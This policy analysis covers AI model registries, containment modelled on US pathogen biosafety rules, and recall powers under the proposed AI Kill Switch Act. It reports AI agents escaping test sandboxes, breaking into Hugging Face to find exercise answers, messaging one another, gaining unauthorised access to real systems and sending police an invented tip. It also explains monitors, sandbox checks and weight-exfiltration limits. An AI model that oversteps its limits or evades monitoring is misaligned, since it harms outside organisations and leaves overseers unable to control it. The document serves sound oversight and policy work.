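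Developers release many versions of the same model, so the design lets them register the versions as a family. A new version needs a full entry only if it exceeds the family's most capable member by about 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer reports only its name. This saves a lot of paperwork, but a developer could exploit it. If four successive versions were each trained with 19% more compute than the last, the fourth would use about twice as much as the original (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0). None of the four would need a full entry unless officials compared each with the last version that had one. Developers would also have to check and correct their entries twice a year, which should limit how long such a gap in the registry could last.

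The registry would not require a licence or set any safety standard. McKernon and colleagues think licensing suits mature industries, where regulators understand the risks and know which precautions work. In 2024 they judged that AI evaluations and security standards were not yet mature enough for licensing. A licence would have slowed releases and antagonised the companies, while enforcing rules whose effects nobody understood well. McKernon and colleagues want the registry to build the government's knowledge first.

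They insist that a registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list policies it could later support, including licensing, limits on who may use the most powerful models, and compulsory off switches. A company that opposes licensing could reasonably see registration as the first step towards it. Registration could still be a good idea, because a government needs the information to find out whether stricter rules are necessary.

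The paper relies first on customers to make developers comply. Businesses would have to confirm that any model above the thresholds was registered, using a public search page or a digital certificate, and would face fines if they didn't. Developers who failed to register could also lose a percentage of their annual turnover. According to the paper, the duty to check is likely to work best between businesses, and there is little point in prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot.

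### Registries in force and on paper

Governments have so far asked for much less than this design would require. The table compares it with the European and Chinese registries, New York's disclosure duty in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), and a bill on foreign developers, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025).

| Registry | Who registers | What it records | What the public can see | Cost of not registering |
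|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | Mainly providers of systems for listed uses, such as education and policing | Contact details and basic facts about the system | Most entries, but not those for policing, migration and border control | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's algorithm registry | Providers of generative services and of algorithms that could sway public opinion | Provider, field of use, self-assessment | Lists of accepted filings | Warning, then a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
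| New York | Large frontier developers | Company, offices, owners, three contacts | Names of the developers that have filed | $1,000 a day |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Foreign developers | Developer and its US agent | Registry of agents | Ban on deployment, which a court can enforce |
| McKernon and colleagues' proposal | Developers of models above the thresholds | The fields listed above | Whether a given model is registered | Share of turnover, and loss of business customers |

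New York opened its portal on November 10, 2026, about seven weeks before the duty takes effect, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own 50% or more.

If the fictional Larkfield were large enough to be covered, its statement would list three people officials could call about Heron, but it wouldn't have to mention Heron, because the required items are only about the company. The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) prescribes the form and could ask for more. The public list will probably be short, since Brookings expects California's matching thresholds to cover only five to eight companies.

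The daily penalty is small for companies of this size. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, about 0.07% of the $500 million in revenue at which the duty begins. The Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a required document, and that penalty might apply to a missing statement. Infobae reports that the state can act against companies that don't register, but that a spokeswoman didn't explain how. New York has the prohibition from Hadfield's scheme but not its private enforcement, because customers have no duty to check the list.

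China's registry began with rules issued in 2021, which the government extended in 2022 and 2023. It is the largest of the group, and the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Under the rules that McKernon and colleagues describe, providers file within ten days of publishing an algorithm. The registry's main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption, so a tool that designed toxins for a few laboratories, with no public audience, might never appear in it.

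McKernon and colleagues regard the EU database as primarily a contact directory, because other parts of the AI Act set the safety requirements. It sorts systems by use, so it is a poor place to look for a general-purpose model that could help with a weapon. The Act covers such models through the separate duty to notify the Commission. Because the high-risk obligations have been postponed to December 2027, the number of entries is not yet a good guide to how many high-risk systems exist.

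The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is mainly a product liability bill. Its registry is meant to let injured Americans sue foreign companies. Before making an AI system available in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent there to accept legal papers, and report any change of agent within 15 days. The bill has no compute or revenue threshold, and its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so the registry could fill up with harmless products.

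Another part of the bill comes close to Hadfield's idea. If a court has no jurisdiction over a developer, the business that deployed its system can be liable instead. This would give an American company a strong financial reason to check whether a foreign supplier could be brought to court, even though the bill doesn't require it to consult the registry.

### Should the entries be public?

McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything confidential. Approved government staff could read the entries, while the public could find out only whether a developer had registered a particular model.

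One reason to limit public access to the registry is to protect trade secrets. Competitors could learn a lot from a rival's architecture and training data, and companies that feared this would fight the law or fill in the form as vaguely as they could. The other reason is security, because thieves and saboteurs could pick targets from a list of data centres and of the people with access to the weights. Test results can be dangerous too, since an account of how testers got a model to help with a toxin would show others how to do it.

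Confidentiality depends on the government's own security, though, and the paper cites two failures. In 2015 attackers based in China obtained 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. A nun and two other pacifists once got into a facility that held 100 tons of enriched uranium and stayed for several hours. A central registry could let a thief steal in one break-in what would otherwise require breaking into every laboratory. The paper leaves the location of hardware out of the registry partly because information that nobody collects can't leak.

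The main reason to make the entries public is that few people would otherwise read them. In September 2026 DIGIT had only just made its first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although staff from elsewhere in the state's financial regulator were already working on the law. If entries were public, outside researchers could notice that a company's test of biological knowledge was too easy, or that two developers had reported very different results for similar models. They could also check whether officials responded to alarming entries. A confidential registry would hide a failure to respond along with the trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues say a private registry would be quicker to set up partly because it would face less public scrutiny, which may be true but is a poor reason to keep it closed.

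Other registries make only some of their contents public. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, publishes a drug's approval status but protects proprietary trial data. New York does something similar for AI, mostly outside its register. Under the text from the New York State Legislature, large developers must say, in the risk summaries they publish with each new frontier model, how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

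Summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally go only to DIGIT, which can share them with other government bodies. The public cannot obtain them under the state's freedom of information law. Infobae reports that DIGIT will work with a new research centre at Binghamton University to review the companies' safety frameworks.

A division of this kind seems better than full disclosure or full secrecy. A thief could learn a lot from detailed test methods and security arrangements, but very little from a company's name and its general account of the risks. Recalls, however, ought to be public. McKernon and colleagues would record whether a model had been recalled, but their search page would confirm only that it was registered. Unless the office also cancelled the registration, a hospital that looked up a recalled model could see that it was registered and assume nothing was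 wrong.

### What officials can learn from self-reports

Each of these registries depends on developers to report on themselves. Officials could still catch some false entries by comparing the numbers. Suppose Larkfield reports that it trained Heron with 5×10^25 operations on a cluster that manages 4×10^19 useful operations a second. The run should have taken:

- 5×10^25 operations ÷ 4×10^19 operations per second = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days

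If electricity records showed that the cluster had worked on Heron at full speed for 90 days, the total would be about 3.1×10^26 operations, six times the reported figure. The proposed form covers the compute used and the cluster's capacity but not the dates of the run, so officials would have to request the dates separately. The paper proposes checking reported compute against an independent assessment, but it doesn't propose an inspection service to make one. The US programme for dangerous pathogens, by contrast, inspects laboratories to confirm what they disclose.

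The proposal requires developers to share the results of evaluations they have run but doesn't require them to run any, so the registry could miss an ability that nobody has tested for. A company that never checked whether its model could help with a nerve agent could truthfully leave that part blank, and would have less to explain than a competitor that checked and found a problem. New York's rules are somewhat better here, because large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. They also face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, if they make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

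Officials can get some information from other people. New York lets members of the public report suspected safety incidents, and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Customers required to check registrations would also notice a missing entry, but only for a model offered to them.

McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public release, although they accept that a model can do harm earlier, if it escapes control during testing or somebody steals the weights. They would wait because early figures are unreliable, developers abandon many experimental models, and a public release greatly increases the number of people who can misuse a system. They would eventually like regulators to see models during development, as regulators already do with drugs before clinical trials and nuclear plants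 from the design stage. Until then, Heron could spend months in training and in use by Larkfield's own staff, with no customers to notice anything, and not appear in the registry.

New York requires a company to be on file before it develops a frontier model, but the state learns about risks later. Current guidance gives developers 30 days after each quarter ends to file their summaries on internal use. If Larkfield's staff began using Heron on January 2, the state might not learn of the risks until April 30, almost four months later.

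The European Commission can learn about a general-purpose model much sooner, because the two-week deadline for notifying it may start during training. The US federal government briefly had a similar source of information under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report planned training above a compute threshold, along with their security measures and the results of relevant safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

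## What would confining a system to a controlled laboratory require?

An official who learns that a dangerous model exists must decide where it may run and who may use it. People use the word "containment" for several different measures. A developer can guard the buildings and computers that hold the weights to prevent unauthorised copying, limit what a system can reach while staff test it, or supply the finished model only to approved users. A developer can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, in 2026 Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests, although none of the models had copied itself out of Anthropic's control.

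The most developed rules of this kind are the American ones for dangerous pathogens, which Anderljung and colleagues took as their closest precedent.

### How the United States confines pathogens

Biosafety levels determine how a laboratory must be built and run, and each level adds to the precautions of the one before. The table follows the descriptions in *Biosafety Levels* and *Biosafety Level Requirements*, both from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department.

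| Level | Organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Open bench, lab coats and gloves, a sink, doors |
| BSL-2 | Moderate risk if someone inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | Restricted entry during work, self-closing doors, a safety cabinet for any procedure that could put infectious droplets into the air |
| BSL-3 | Can spread through the air and kill | Restricted entry at all times, all work inside cabinets, two interlocked doors, air that flows inwards, medical checks on staff |
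| BSL-4 | High risk of airborne, life-threatening disease with no vaccine or treatment | Separate building or isolated zone, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on leaving, decontamination of everything that goes out |

The biosafety level depends on the project as well as the organism. The lead scientist sets it together with the institution's biosafety staff and committee. They consider how the organism spreads, how small a dose causes disease, what the experiment involves and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.

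A separate scheme, the Federal Select Agent Program, controls who may hold the most dangerous organisms and toxins. Its list includes Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. To hold one, a laboratory submits a form naming the agents, the people who will handle them, the work and the rooms. Officials then inspect the site and issue a certificate only once it meets every requirement. The programme calls this registration, but it works as a licence because officials can refuse, suspend or revoke the certificate.

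The FBI checks the records of everyone who asks for access, looking for such things as serious criminal convictions and illegal drug use. Its clearance lasts three years. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. A laboratory needs permission before it sends an agent to another laboratory, and it must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, 230 organisations held registrations at the end of the year, eight of them with approval for BSL-4 work, and 8,902 people had clearance. During the year, officials carried out 196 inspections, barred 18 people, and did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

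Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One lost agent was later found, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as someone using up a vial without updating the inventory.

They also reported 273 releases, meaning events that exposed a worker or let an agent past the first barrier. Of these reports, 83 came from registered laboratories and 190 from unregistered ones, such as clinical laboratories that may handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. Nobody fell ill, but 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards, 876 of them because of releases at unregistered laboratories.

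The programme reports no deaths among workers in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003, and no known illness among the public from the laboratories' work. That is a good record, but it cannot show how many accidents there would have been without the rules.

Inspection also depends on steady funding. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. It had met the target every time in the three previous years, but in autumn 2025 a lapse in government funding limited its work for 43 days.

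### What carries over to AI

Much of this could apply to AI with little change. An authority could inspect a site before a developer trains a dangerous model there, clear each staff member by name and approve each transfer of the weights. It could also match the precautions to the experiment. A model that answers written questions about viruses needs less confinement than the same model with software tools and a network connection. The number of sites is manageable because few companies train frontier models.

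Physical barriers work less well for AI systems. Someone can steal a model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place, so an inspector could not discover the theft by counting files the way they could discover a stolen vial by checking the inventory. The inspector would need a log of every time someone read the files.

Unlike a virus in a locked freezer, a model on a guarded server can do harm without leaving the building, because it can act on distant computers through any connection it has. It can also search for weaknesses in its own confinement, which no pathogen does.

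In other respects AI is easier to confine than a virus. A copied frontier model needs expensive hardware to run, whereas an escaped virus reproduces in its hosts. A developer can also shut down a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

The select-agent rules work partly because biologists can identify the listed organisms, but there is no agreed list of dangerous models. The 190 reports from unregistered laboratories suggest that staff may take the most risks with a model that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous.

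### Guarding the weights

A rule on weights would first require the developer to list every place it keeps a copy, including copies saved during training, and every person and program able to read one. It would also require checks on those people and a block on unapproved outgoing traffic. The developer would have to report immediately any copy it could not account for.

Anthropic took some of these steps in the spring of 2026, after its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams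 stopped developing most new features. The company wanted to guard against both thieves and its own models, which might hack their way out of its systems.

An inspector could compare the list of approved accounts with the computers' logs and ask about any account that appeared in only one of them. The inspector could also try to send out a harmless file as big as the weights. Suppose a model consists of a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte:

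- 10^12 numbers × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes
- 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per hour = 1,000 hours, or about 42 days

Capping outgoing traffic at 1 gigabyte an hour would give security staff about six weeks to notice a theft. The cap would have to leave room for answers to customers, but text takes up little space. An official could run all these checks without knowing what the model can do.

### Limiting what a system can reach during a test

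Confining a system under test is harder, because developers remove some of its safeguards to find out how capable it is. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service.

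According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the exercises.

There had been warnings for weeks, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) using the internet without permission. Agents were also leaving messages for one another. The managers who handled the later problems did not know how significant this was.
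- **July 4 and 5:** heavy activity by the agents knocked out the shared service. Security staff opened an incident, closed some of the gaps, later rebuilt the service and let the tests resume.
- **July 8:** the agents were back on the internet.
- **July 11 and 12:** they broke into Hugging Face's servers and spread across several groups of them.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, announced it publicly.
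- **July 19 to 21:** an alarm at OpenAI went off. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its part the day after.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused some training. On August 26 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in training or tests. If the monitoring raises an alert of the most severe kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

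OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that calculation afterwards, knowing what to look for, so the warning before a different kind of escape could be much shorter.

Anthropic responded to the news by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest to April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside partner whose test environment it was using, had noticed the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

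Here the models did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left an internet connection open. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had none. In the most serious case, Claude extracted login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another case, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real computers.

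The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 inferred that its target might be real but then reasoned that it wasn't, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. A containment rule could hardly rely on a model to stop itself.

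If someone had checked the connection before each run, they would have found the open path at Irregular. The same check would have passed OpenAI's sandbox, whose flaw nobody knew about, so a rule would need live monitoring as well. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models, with safeguards reduced, to follow a set of practices that could serve as a first draft:

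- run the test in a hardened sandbox, without internet access unless the test needs it, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox;
- confirm that the exercise can be solved;
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the run if it goes beyond those limits.

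Solvable exercises matter because agents that get stuck look for other ways to finish. Of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another while attacking Hugging Face.

An inspector could arrive without notice, try to reach an outside address from the sandbox, and stage a mock escape to see how quickly staff respond. Reading a sample of past runs would achieve much less. With six bad runs among 141,006, an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Inspectors would therefore need software that searches the complete records.

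Anthropic later ran a much larger search of 481 million transcripts and by September had counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a different group of cases, in which Claude had acted improperly on real websites, including federal, state and local government sites, outside any hacking exercise. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model exploited a flaw in a university's server to complete a calculation and another submitted a real government form. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, and the department called the delay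 unacceptable.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, although it considers the real-world effects of the bypasses minimal. Its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in a trial, but that is little evidence of how they would handle a new one.

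The cutoff has a price. A model that never touches a live website in testing may behave unexpectedly when customers let it use one.

### Supplying only approved users

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because its hacking ability had improved sharply. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was really much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better it was in practice at finding them.

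The restriction gave defenders a short head start. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By the end of August Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

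If a legislature required this kind of release, the developer would have to verify who each customer was and what they wanted the model for. It would also have to log customers' use, ban them from sharing access, and cut off anyone who broke the terms. An inspector could pick accounts at random and check that each belonged to a vetted person, or try to open an account under a false name.

The rule would have to cover what customers connect the model to, as well as who they are. Claude Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for approved partners, and at the end of August Anthropic was still writing the containment practices those partners would follow.

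Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a different lesson from the attack on the company. In a comment that OpenAI published with its first account, he called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The attack lends this view some support, because any list of approved defenders will leave out some of the organisations that get attacked. Hugging Face's staff had already begun to contain and investigate the intrusion with their own open-source models when OpenAI got in touch, and OpenAI added the company to its programme of trusted access for cyber defenders only afterwards.

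This is a good argument against long restrictions on models that can hack. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon, so confinement mainly delays attackers, and defenders can use the delay only if they have the model. The argument is weaker for a model that could design a pathogen. Engineers can often patch software within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute, so wide access would probably help an attacker sooner than it protected anyone.

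Confinement also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer says about its model. OpenAI and Anthropic both dealt with this by inviting investigators. METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their own report on the behaviour of OpenAI's models. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide access, for an initial eight weeks, to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. These are serious arrangements, but each company decided whether to let investigators in. A law could give that decision to the authority.

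Using more testers increases the risk, since all four incidents that Anthropic had counted by September happened in an outside partner's test environments. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, which gave the model internet access by design.

The pathogen rules suggest a way to confine a system while still allowing outside checks. Universities and other academic institutions make up 36% of the registered organisations, and laboratories completed 188 approved transfers in 2024, so independent scientists can study a dangerous organism that is not on general sale. A government could similarly approve a few university or public laboratories to examine a confined model on the developer's premises or over a guarded connection. These laboratories would not need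 their own copies of the weights, and they would have to follow the same testing rules as everyone else.

### Systems that nobody has released

The AI Act is much less clear about a model in testing than about one on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a system or model on the market or into service. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach.

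The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it no longer applies once a model attacks a real company. But Article 3 defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and nobody at OpenAI intended the models to leave the simulation. The evaluations in which Anthropic sent Claude to live websites fit this definition better.

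The Commission could also point out that the exclusion ends when a model goes on the market. OpenAI described only its research model as pre-release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. Article 52 can also require a developer to notify the Commission while a model is still in training, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, so the argument may soon be tested.

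American law has a similar gap. The attack on Hugging Face injured no one, so it would not count as a reportable loss of control under California's SB 53. The AI Kill Switch Act would exclude incidents during structured testing. The summaries on internal use that New York will require from January will narrow the gap.

A federal executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to design a review of frontier models before their public release. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reported in August that officials had finished the framework but not published it. The political consultant Joe Borelli wants the order to cover systems that companies use only internally. His Washington Examiner opinion piece, *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), likens the July escape to a "lab leak" from gain-of-function research,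 in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous.

That comparison is stronger as a legal argument than as a biological one. The select-agent rules apply as soon as a laboratory holds a listed organism, even if it never plans to sell anything, and they mostly govern research and diagnosis. A similar rule for AI would apply once a developer had good reason to think that a model in training could help to kill people.

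LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, considers the companies' voluntary reports insufficient. Its US policy director, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more government insight into how companies use models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. If those seven days run from discovery, the deadline would have made little difference to Anthropic's July cases. The company published them six days after finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

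## How would an ordered recall work?

The developer of a hosted model controls the servers it runs on, so a recall order would be an instruction to the developer. The order need not require a complete shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a plan for handling incidents with frontier models, lists 20 restrictions, from blocking one user to destroying the model. It also suggests moving customers back to an earlier version. The main options differ considerably in how much they would disrupt the people who depend on the model.

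| Measure | What the developer does | Cost to dependent users |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off some users | Blocks suspect accounts, or keeps only an approved list | Innocent users lose access if the developer draws the line badly |
| Slow the model | Caps prompts, users or applications | Work takes longer, and agents may stall partway through a task |
| Disable one ability | Filters certain outputs, or removes web browsing, outside tools or fine-tuning | Products that need that ability break, while others keep working |
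| Return to an earlier version | Moves customers to an older model | Results get worse, and software tuned to the newer model may need changes |
| Stop the model | Withdraws it from everyone | Every product built on it fails unless it has a substitute |

The right measure depends on how the model is doing harm. In one of the paper's fictional cases, a company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

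A cap would do much less to stop somebody designing a pathogen, who might need only one good answer. In that case, the paper suggests keeping the model available only to safety-critical users and moving everyone else to the previous generation until the developer has closed the loophole. This works only if the previous generation doesn't have the same loophole.

Partial measures sometimes fail. In another of the fictional cases, attackers find new ways past a model's filters faster than its developer can block them, and the model gives out instructions for making airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected but realises that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

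A shutdown can itself kill people if a hospital or a power company relies on the model. *Deployment Corrections* therefore recommends that developers and safety-critical customers agree on a substitute beforehand and write it into their contracts. The substitute could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

Companies also have to decide who may stop a model. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull a cord to halt it, and Amazon gave its customer service agents a similar power to remove defective products from sale. An AI company that let only its chief executive stop a model would make fewer needless stops, but could lose hours in a real emergency.

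Some of what a recall would need already exists. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, counts four vendors with partial arrangements for slowing, suspending or retiring their services. OpenAI, for example, emails customers before it retires a model and gives them time to move. Customers would have much less time after an emergency order. Some businesses have started to ask for off switches in their contracts with AI suppliers, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

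### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

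Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules. The rules would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to:

- stop a system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky;
- shut the system down.

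The provisions on intermediate measures are weaker because the Secretary only has to consider requiring them. These measures would require companies to be able to slow a system, disable one of its abilities, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such steps could disrupt critical infrastructure. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the ability to slow a system as a requirement, but the bill's text would allow the rules to omit it.

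An emergency order would require one of the bill's four kinds of covered incident: interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes enough deaths or damage, concealment from a monitor, or loss of control, in which the system pursues an unintended goal. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

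A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary then determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

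The company would have to comply as soon as practicable. It would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had carried the order out. Officials would then have to check this, for instance through an audit or a site inspection. The Secretary would have to explain the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

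Preserving the weights lets investigators study the failure and the company bring the system back later. It also means the dangerous model still exists, so somebody has to guard it.

### A recall from discovery to appeal

Suppose the bill is law and covers the fictional Larkfield. A vaccine manufacturer has connected its purchasing system to Heron, Larkfield's research assistant for biologists.

- **March 1, 2027:** Larkfield's engineers discover that Heron has been buying laboratory supplies and hiding the purchases from monitoring software. This is concealment, so it counts as a covered incident even though nobody has come to harm.
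- **March 16:** Larkfield reports it on the last permitted day.
- **March 18, noon:** the Secretary orders Larkfield to suspend Heron for all customers. By evening Larkfield has stopped the service, saved the weights and telemetry, notified its customers and confirmed that it has complied. Officials start their audit.
- **March 20, just before noon:** Larkfield asks the Secretary to reconsider, barely within the 48-hour limit. It argues that a proportionate order would have disabled only Heron's purchasing. The petition does not suspend the order, so Heron stays off.
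- **March 25:** five days have passed without an answer, which the bill treats as a refusal.
- **May 17:** this is the last day on which Larkfield can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Heron could have kept buying supplies for 17 days after the discovery unless Larkfield had stopped it voluntarily. The Secretary could act sooner on a tip from someone else, because an order does not require a report from the company.

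The manufacturer loses its laboratory software on March 18 with a few hours' notice at most. It has no right to petition the Secretary, because the bill gives that right only to the company under the order. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order and no procedure for restoring a repaired system. For voluntary shutdowns, *Deployment Corrections* proposes that the developer test the repair, possibly with outside experts certifying the result, before restoring service.

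A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The Secretary could impose either only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The larger figure would frighten a company that had only just met the bill's $500 million revenue threshold, because it is about 15 times what such a company earns from its AI in a day. For a much bigger company, obeying could cost more than paying:

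- $20 million a day × 365 days = $7.3 billion a year

Penalties alone might not make a company shut down a system that brings in more revenue than the penalties would cost. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order compliance.

The government would have no means of its own to shut down an AI system. As DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out, a shutdown would still depend on private companies cooperating.

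### What an order could not reach

The first limit is timing. The Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so evidence that one is likely would not be enough. Suppose outside researchers showed that Heron could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If Heron had hidden nothing and nobody had yet used it to cause harm, the Secretary could not order Larkfield to do anything. The intermediate measures are meant for a "credible risk" of an incident, but the bill would only require companies to be able to take them, and the Secretary could not order their use before an incident.

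Some of the bill's supporters have overlooked that a dangerous ability is not one of the four kinds of incident. Lieu's office quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as welcoming a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The office also presents the bill as an answer to the problem with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to them because of their hacking abilities. The bill would not have provided a better tool than export controls unless one of the models had also done something that counted as an incident.

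The power would also cover few companies. It would apply only to a company that operates a sufficiently expensive system, or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The bill therefore excludes companies that use a model only internally, however dangerous the model is. It also excludes companies that only publish weights, although an order could not retrieve the copies anyway.

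In TechTarget's interview, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reads the bill as covering both the developers of frontier models and the first businesses that build products on those models. That is broader than the state laws. She does not expect the bill to cover companies that only use the products.

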